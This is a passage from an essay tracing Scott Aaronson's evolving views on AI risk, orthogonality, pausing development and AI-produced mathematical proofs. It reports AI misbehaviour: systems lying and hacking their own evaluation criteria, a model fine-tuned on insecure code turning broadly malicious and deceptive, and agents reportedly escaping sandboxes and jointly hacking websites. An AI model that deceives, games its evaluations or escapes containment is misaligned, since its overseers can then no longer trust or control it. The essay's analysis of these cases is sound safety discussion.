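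Tom Bouely offered counterexamples. Fritz Haber, a brilliant chemist, turned chlorine gas into a weapon for Germany in the First World War. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson made lasting contributions to statistics and also promoted eugenics and racist theories. The engineers who built Germany's rockets knew that concentration camp prisoners were doing the labour. Aaronson replied that the good side had better scientists who built better weapons. Bouely's examples don't refute Aaronson, since a tendency can have exceptions, but Aaronson's list of Allied scientists doesn't prove that the tendency exists.

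The rest of his reply to Bouely damages his case more than the list does. Aaronson wrote that, in his experience, kindliness has "no correlation whatsoever" with education or intelligence, but the ability to make morally justified decisions in unfamiliar situations does correlate with them. Kindliness is much closer to a goal, while good moral judgment is closer to a skill. If he is right about both, more intelligent people are better at working out what is right but no more inclined to care about others, which is very nearly what the orthogonality thesis would predict. Yudkowsky is afraid of a superintelligence with excellent moral judgment and no kindliness.

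### What does GPT want?

Aaronson's last argument is his best, because it is about actual AI systems. He asked what ChatGPT's goal is. One could say that it is to be friendly, helpful and inoffensive, or to predict the next token as accurately as possible, or both, or neither. He suggested that future AIs might also have partial goals, changeable goals, or goals that depend on how one describes them. The paperclip story assumes a machine that pursues one goal forever, which neither GPT nor most people do.

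The computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed in the comments. He saw no reason to expect a superintelligence to pursue a single goal, since even the much less intelligent systems of 2023 didn't. He also doubted that an AI could behave perfectly until the moment it seized power. AI systems still mislabelled pictures in embarrassing ways more than a decade after the breakthrough in image recognition. He argued that if they couldn't be fully reliable at tasks even after training on huge amounts of data, they wouldn't be fully reliable at deception either.

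Aaronson had said something similar to Filan. He expected AIs to learn to lie gradually and in full view, as they learn everything else. Someone had asked GPT for a sorting program that treated the number five differently, but hid this from anyone inspecting the code. But GPT wrote a condition named "not five". Aaronson said it was about as good at deceit as a preschooler.

This part of the case has held up fairly well. In his 2025 post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, about the book of that name by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Aaronson wrote that AI systems had already lied to humans in pursuit of a goal and hacked the criteria for their own evaluation. People caught them, as he and Barak had expected. But catching early lies helps only if someone then fixes the cause, and an AI doesn't have to deceive flawlessly to do great harm, just as some human fraudsters make mistakes and still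 get away with it for decades.

Having many goals isn't clearly safer than having one, either. One commenter, raginrayguns, brought up the Martians in Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, who might blow up the Earth for basically aesthetic reasons. Another, Darian, doubted the orthogonality thesis because humans drifted away from what natural selection favored as they became more intelligent, and some even choose celibacy. This is a good example of a mind that doesn't stay fixed on one objective, but it should worry anyone who trains an AI, because millions of years of selection for reproduction didn't prevent the drift.

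### Good and evil in trained models

By 2025 researchers had experiments to argue from, not only examples about monks and Martians. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they gave the finished model extra training. They used examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. Afterwards, even on subjects unrelated to code, the model argued that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. The team had asked experts beforehand how surprising various results would be, including this one without singling it out, and the experts rated it extremely surprising.

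In *The Evil Vector*, Aaronson called this result the most surprising and important discovery so far in the young field of alignment. The training seemed to have shifted the model along a single internal direction that runs from good to evil. It now looked as if telling an AI to be good and trusting it to work out the rest might partly work, because many kinds of good behaviour were so closely linked that changing one changed the others. Alignment researchers had spent years explaining why that approach would fail. Even Yudkowsky wrote that the result was "possibly" the best alignment news he had heard all year, though he went on to argue that everyone would still die.

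The result supports what Aaronson told Yudkowsky in 2023, that GPT-like systems learn facts and values together. But it counts against another part of the Pretty Large Angle Thesis, his assumption that separating intelligence from good goals takes effort, because narrow training on bad code separated them as a side effect. Aaronson himself wrote that an evil AI was apparently easier to build than many people had imagined.

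He was also careful not to treat the finding as evidence for moral realism. The model had presumably picked up what the people who wrote its training text generally regard as good and evil, and it might still go catastrophically wrong in a situation unlike anything in that text. It had learned the difference "merely between playing good and evil characters". The experiment shows that a model can know morality quite well without being moved by it, because it has to know what people consider evil in order to produce it on so many subjects.

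In *On Emergent Misalignment*, Mowshowitz described the models' behaviour as "antinormative". They did whatever would sound most evil at that moment, without any strategy. A scheming superintelligence would presumably avoid praising Hitler, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether anyone would notice one.

One of Aaronson's readers wondered whether the training had just reversed the superficial good behavior that companies train into a model at the end. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, rejected a similar explanation in a talk also called *Emergent Misalignment*. Base models, which haven't had that final training, showed the same effect and were if anything worse. So the association between different kinds of wrongdoing seems to come from the human writing the models were trained on, as Aaronson supposed.

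Later work suggests that a single good-to-evil slider is too simple. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the misalignment was broad but uneven across questions, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training helped predict which answers would be misaligned. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice tend to make harmful recommendations. Researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects.

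Aaronson returned to orthogonality in 2025, when he discussed it with Soares at LessOnline, a rationalist blogging conference in Berkeley. The day before, he told a commenter that in human terms the thesis meant that having a PhD doesn't make anyone less likely to become a Nazi. He was sceptical of strong forms of it, but he called it "a huge question" with no obvious answer. *Guess I'm A Rationalist Now* mentions the conversation with Soares but not what either man said. Aaronson had rejected the practical version of the thesis in 2023, but by the time he met Soares he was writing that he didn't know whether it was true.

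He had also come to doubt that human values would be good enough. A reader of his post on the evil vector had mentioned the ancient Greeks, who reportedly left unwanted children in the wilderness to die. A model trained only on their writings might have learned that this was acceptable. In the comments on his post about the book, Aaronson wrote that an AI more powerful than any human would plausibly also need to be more moral than any human. An AI with only the average morality of people today seemed "pretty terrifying" to him.

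## Did he want AI development to go ahead, and does he still?

In March 2023 Aaronson wanted AI development to go ahead, though "with extreme caution". Shmi, the first person to comment on his post, asked how that differed from regular caution. Aaronson replied that his extreme caution might look like "reckless abandon" to Yudkowsky, but he hoped it was close to what Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, would call regular caution.

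This shows where he stands relative to his friends, but a company couldn't use it to decide what to do or when to stop. In the post, Aaronson also endorsed a statement on planning for advanced AI by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and hoped that society would hold OpenAI to it. That is the closest the post comes to a standard.

### The case against a ban

Two weeks earlier, Aaronson had given several reasons besides curiosity and the lesson he drew from nuclear power for not shutting language models down. One was that they had done so little harm. He suggested that wonder should outweigh fear until their concrete harm reached 0.001 percent of the harm people accept from cars, power saws and toasters.

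That threshold is lower than it sounds. About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year, and 0.001 percent of that is 12 deaths. A product with a hundred million users could exceed the threshold while being far from able to end the world. The threshold might also give no warning of a machine that could end the world, because such a machine might cause fewer deaths than that until it did.

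He also worried that if safety advocates called every rude or mistaken chatbot a "dangerous alignment failure" and demanded its removal, the public would soon dismiss their warnings, just as serious problems were arriving. And he thought bans were dangerous in themselves because governments have to enforce them, as with the surveillance and prisons of the War on Drugs.

The worry about crying wolf was sensible, but it concerned how to talk about the chatbots of 2023, and the people writing to Aaronson were mostly afraid of GPT-6 or GPT-7. Of these reasons, only the burden of enforcement applies equally well to models not yet built.

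### Six months

In late March 2023 more than a thousand people, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in scaling models such as GPT, by government order if necessary. Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* that the letter didn't go nearly far enough. He wanted to stop scaling until someone solved alignment, and to enforce the shutdown with military strikes on data centres if needed.

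Aaronson replied in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, on 30 March. He didn't rule out that advanced AI would eventually need the same safeguards as nuclear weapons, and he said that one major human tragedy caused by a generative model might be enough to make him support a pause. But first he had four questions for the signatories:

1. Would their reasoning also have paused the printing press, radio, airplanes and the Internet?
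2. Why six months, and not six weeks or six years?
3. How would anyone ever know that it was safe to resume?
4. Had they been ridiculing GPT as a scam until about a week ago, and if so, how could it now be an existential danger?

He granted that Yudkowsky's camp could answer all four. They would say that AI is unlike other technologies because it could become to people what people are to orangutans, and that a six-month pause is much too short but better than nothing. They would also say that it will be safe to resume when researchers can explain mathematically why their AIs won't do anything bad, and that GPT-4 is terrifying because it is so impressive. He objected to signatories who called GPT dangerous while still belittling it. He joked that six months was long enough to get papers into AI conferences before the next model made them obsolete.

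A commenter called Damian gave good answers without sharing Yudkowsky's certainty. He said he would have paused radio development too, if adding vacuum tubes had made radios able to read minds within months and nobody knew why. He would let AI development resume once developers could tell whether they were creating an immediate danger, which is no more than people ask of a chemical plant. He answered the fourth question by saying that a thousand fireworks strapped to a stick make a bad gun, but a dangerous one. He later added that a pause would be useful as practice, because nobody should test a sprinkler system for the first time in a burning building. For that purpose, it hardly matters whether six months is the right length.

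The computer scientist Henry Kautz expected a government moratorium to drag on for years while China charged ahead. Another commenter pointed out that the United States was already slowing China by blocking exports of the best AI chips. Aaronson read the letter mainly as a request to a few leading companies to voluntarily stop development and study the models they had.

Aaronson wanted to see his 10-year-old daughter and 6-year-old son grow up. But his main reason for not signing was that the story that starts with training GPT-5 and ends with the sudden death of all carbon-based life had "a few too many gaps" for him to fill in. He could complete it in his imagination, but he could equally imagine GPT-5 saving the world from human stupidity, and he didn't see why the first story was a thousand or a million times likelier.

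A commenter called Pat replied that even odds of doom would be reason enough to stop. Aaronson answered that Yudkowsky seemed to put doom above 99 percent, whereas he himself found the two stories comparably likely when he thought about GPT-4 and its plausible successors. This responds to Yudkowsky's view but doesn't address Pat's objection. A 2 percent chance that AI destroys humanity can be offset by a 2 percent chance that it saves us, but a 50 percent chance of doom could be offset only if humanity had at least an even chance of dying out anyway. The size of the risk matters as well as the ratio. Damian took a threat to his family very seriously once it reached about one in 10,000, and Aaronson's own estimate of 2 percent was 200 times that.

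A couple of days later, in *Quips are what I've got*, Aaronson wrote that he didn't have "any belief system at all" for deciding questions as large as whether to pause AI. He said he had jokes and metaphors, and that he tried to do right on smaller questions. This makes his vote for proceeding seem weaker than it did in early March.

### Regulation and a grant

By 2025 Aaronson wanted governments to step in. Commenting on a draft of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he still doubted the orthogonality thesis in practice. He also felt sure that the book hadn't fully accounted for practical bottlenecks in its scenario, in which an AI copies itself across the Internet, builds robot factories, and releases self-replicating nanotechnology that consumes the surface of the earth within hours or days. But he thought that a reader who agreed with even a quarter of the book would conclude that governments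 need to be more cautious about AI, and that citizens should press them if they aren't.

His view of the companies had changed. In 2023 he had hoped that society would hold OpenAI to Altman's statement. Now he wrote that AI companies were racing each other and "discarding their previous explicit commitments to safety, transparency, and the public good" when those got in the way. If so, society can't rely much on caution that depends on the companies' promises.

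He could also see more clearly what to ask for. In 2008 he usually replied to Yudkowsky's followers by asking what they wanted him to do about AI risk, and he still thinks that was a fair reply at the time. He thinks one can argue that Yudkowsky's warnings sped AI up, by drawing the attention of people who later founded or funded DeepMind and OpenAI. By 2025, he told a commenter, the requests had become straightforward: safety and transparency regulation and more alignment research, neither of which is a pause in development.

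Aaronson's own contribution was to alignment research. Good Ventures, a foundation, lists a three-year, $1.65 million grant to the University of Texas for work he leads, recommended by Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving). In *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, Aaronson said he would use the money to build a group of students and postdocs to study how to interpret what happens inside neural networks, how to use cryptographic backdoors, and how models behave in situations unlike their training. He also wanted the group to be a "consulting shop" for alignment researchers with theoretical problems. When he published his talk *Theory and AI Alignment* in December 2025, he used the opening to recruit doctoral students. In February 2026, he invited Soares to Austin to discuss the book (Aaronson 2026).

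### "The wild prophecies have come true"

On 15 September 2026 Aaronson published *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*. He began with what sceptical computer scientists, himself included, used to say around 2006. They thought it wildly implausible that a superintelligence would emerge from some hacker's basement and take over the world without warning. First, they said, AI agents would break out of containment and conspire to hack websites in pursuit of strange goals. Then AIs would solve major mathematical problems, perhaps even the Millennium Problems (seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize), and that would be the time to panic.

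Aaronson wrote that "the wild prophecies have come true". By his account, AI agents had already escaped from their sandboxes, the closed-off environments in which developers run them, and worked together to hack websites. He treated these incidents as the warning signs that he and his colleagues had asked for.

A week before the post, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a smoothly flowing fluid can break down. They can, at least if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI spent at least about $15 million on computing to produce the 166-page solution, and Aaronson doubted that any human had yet read and understood it.

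He summed up his new position as the sceptical position of 2006, updated for late 2026, followed by a three-line scream. He thought that if he had seen the recent news twenty years earlier, he would have agreed that it looked like the beginning of a Singularity, the runaway growth of machine intelligence. He no longer expected anyone to need him to prove another theorem, and he had no idea what careers to suggest to his graduate students. He wrote that Yudkowsky had been right about "the greatest challenge facing civilization in our lifetimes" and that he himself had been wrong.

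Aaronson did not accept Yudkowsky's further prediction that everyone will die. A person can be right that a war is the greatest danger facing a country and still be wrong that the country will lose it. Aaronson wrote that there was "enormous uncertainty" about the rest of our lives, and that they would mostly revolve around how well people managed to direct AI toward human flourishing.

The sceptics of 2006 were also right that the warnings came first. But in 2022 Aaronson had expected to see a disaster coming decades in advance. In November 2026, in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, he reported that many of the smartest people he knew now expected AI to start improving itself, and the known world to end, within 12 to 18 months.

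As a warning sign, an AI's escape is better evidence for Yudkowsky's fears than its proof of a theorem, because the escape shows the AI doing what its makers tried to prevent, not just that it is powerful. Even so, an escape falls far short of showing that a more capable model would kill everyone.

Aaronson doesn't seem to have restated his Faust parameter or his risk estimate since 2023, but his mood has changed. On 24 November 2026, he wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that he would pray for a world his children would be glad to inhabit "at the bottom of this terrifying rollercoaster". He doesn't seem to have called for a halt, though. In September he asked readers to change their beliefs, and the most specific policies he has backed appear to be the regulation and research he named in 2025.

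Others think even a moderate slowdown would be a mistake. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. On this view, AI progress depends on investment in the short run and better chips in the long run, and a pause would scare off investors and make the momentum very hard to regain. If a pause meant never developing superintelligence, the case for taking the risk now would be stronger, because humanity would lose the benefits permanently. But chips would keep improving even without those investors, so the argument better supports a long delay than a permanent loss.

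### What has the bargain paid so far?

AI has now solved one of the two mathematical problems on Aaronson's 2023 list of prizes. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. In its simplest form, the hypothesis concerns a rule of thumb that treats each whole number x as having a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime. Below one million, the rule predicts about 78,627 primes, and there are 78,498. The hypothesis is that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to. For one million, that square root is 1,000. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day independent mathematicians announced that several different checkers had accepted the proof, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved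 math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

P versus NP was still open in early December, but AI had come closer to settling it. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that Aaronson says people have regarded as a warm-up since the late 1970s. It concerns the permanent of an n-by-n table of numbers. To compute it directly, one picks an entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiplies them, and adds up the products for every possible choice. Anthropic proved that any circuit of additions and multiplications that computes the permanent needs at least exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) steps, for some positive constant c. The polynomial n^k equals exp(k log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of log n, so no polynomial number of steps is enough. Aaronson raised his confidence that P ≠ NP from 95 to 96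 percent. It had been 97 until AI refuted a stronger conjecture about how long hard problems take.

But the bargain was for everyone to learn the answers. Someone who read one line of the Riemann proof every second, for eight hours a day, would need about 600 days to finish, and probably still wouldn't understand it. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can "explain and distill and reconstruct the ideas for themselves". He thinks that will take years.

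Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had run into the same difficulty in October. OpenAI's release of 372 mathematical results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which says roughly that many optimization problems are hard even to approximate well. She had been trying to prove it for as long as he had known her. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson quoted her texts from that night. She wrote that the proof read like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics", cited earlier results without saying why they applied, and was impossible to read without AI help. She had to ask another OpenAI model to piece together the central claims. But she also thought there was a lot to learn "from the aliens".

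So, at least for now, humanity can have an answer without understanding it. Being told only whether a statement is true adds little for someone who was already 96 percent sure, and Aaronson was mostly curious about why. People can still come to understand the reason later. On the same day as the VP ≠ VNP proofs, three computer scientists posted a faster method for a classic network problem that Moshkovitz had once spent about two years on. AI had produced the main ideas, and the three had then checked, simplified and clarified them. But people have to do that work, so with proofs like these, humanity would have to survive for years after getting an answer before the bargain gave Aaronson the understanding he wanted.

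One of Aaronson's readers valued the Riemann proof less than he does, calling it "cool" but preferring cures for a few diseases or a working fusion reactor.

Yudkowsky saw the proof mainly as a danger. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him comparing it to a private company having enriched a million tons of uranium to 15 percent, which is below weapons grade but on the way to it. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including building better AI. If he is right, those methods may raise the risk faster than they deliver the rest of Aaronson's list, because nobody has a proof checker for answers to questions like what consciousness is or why anything exists.
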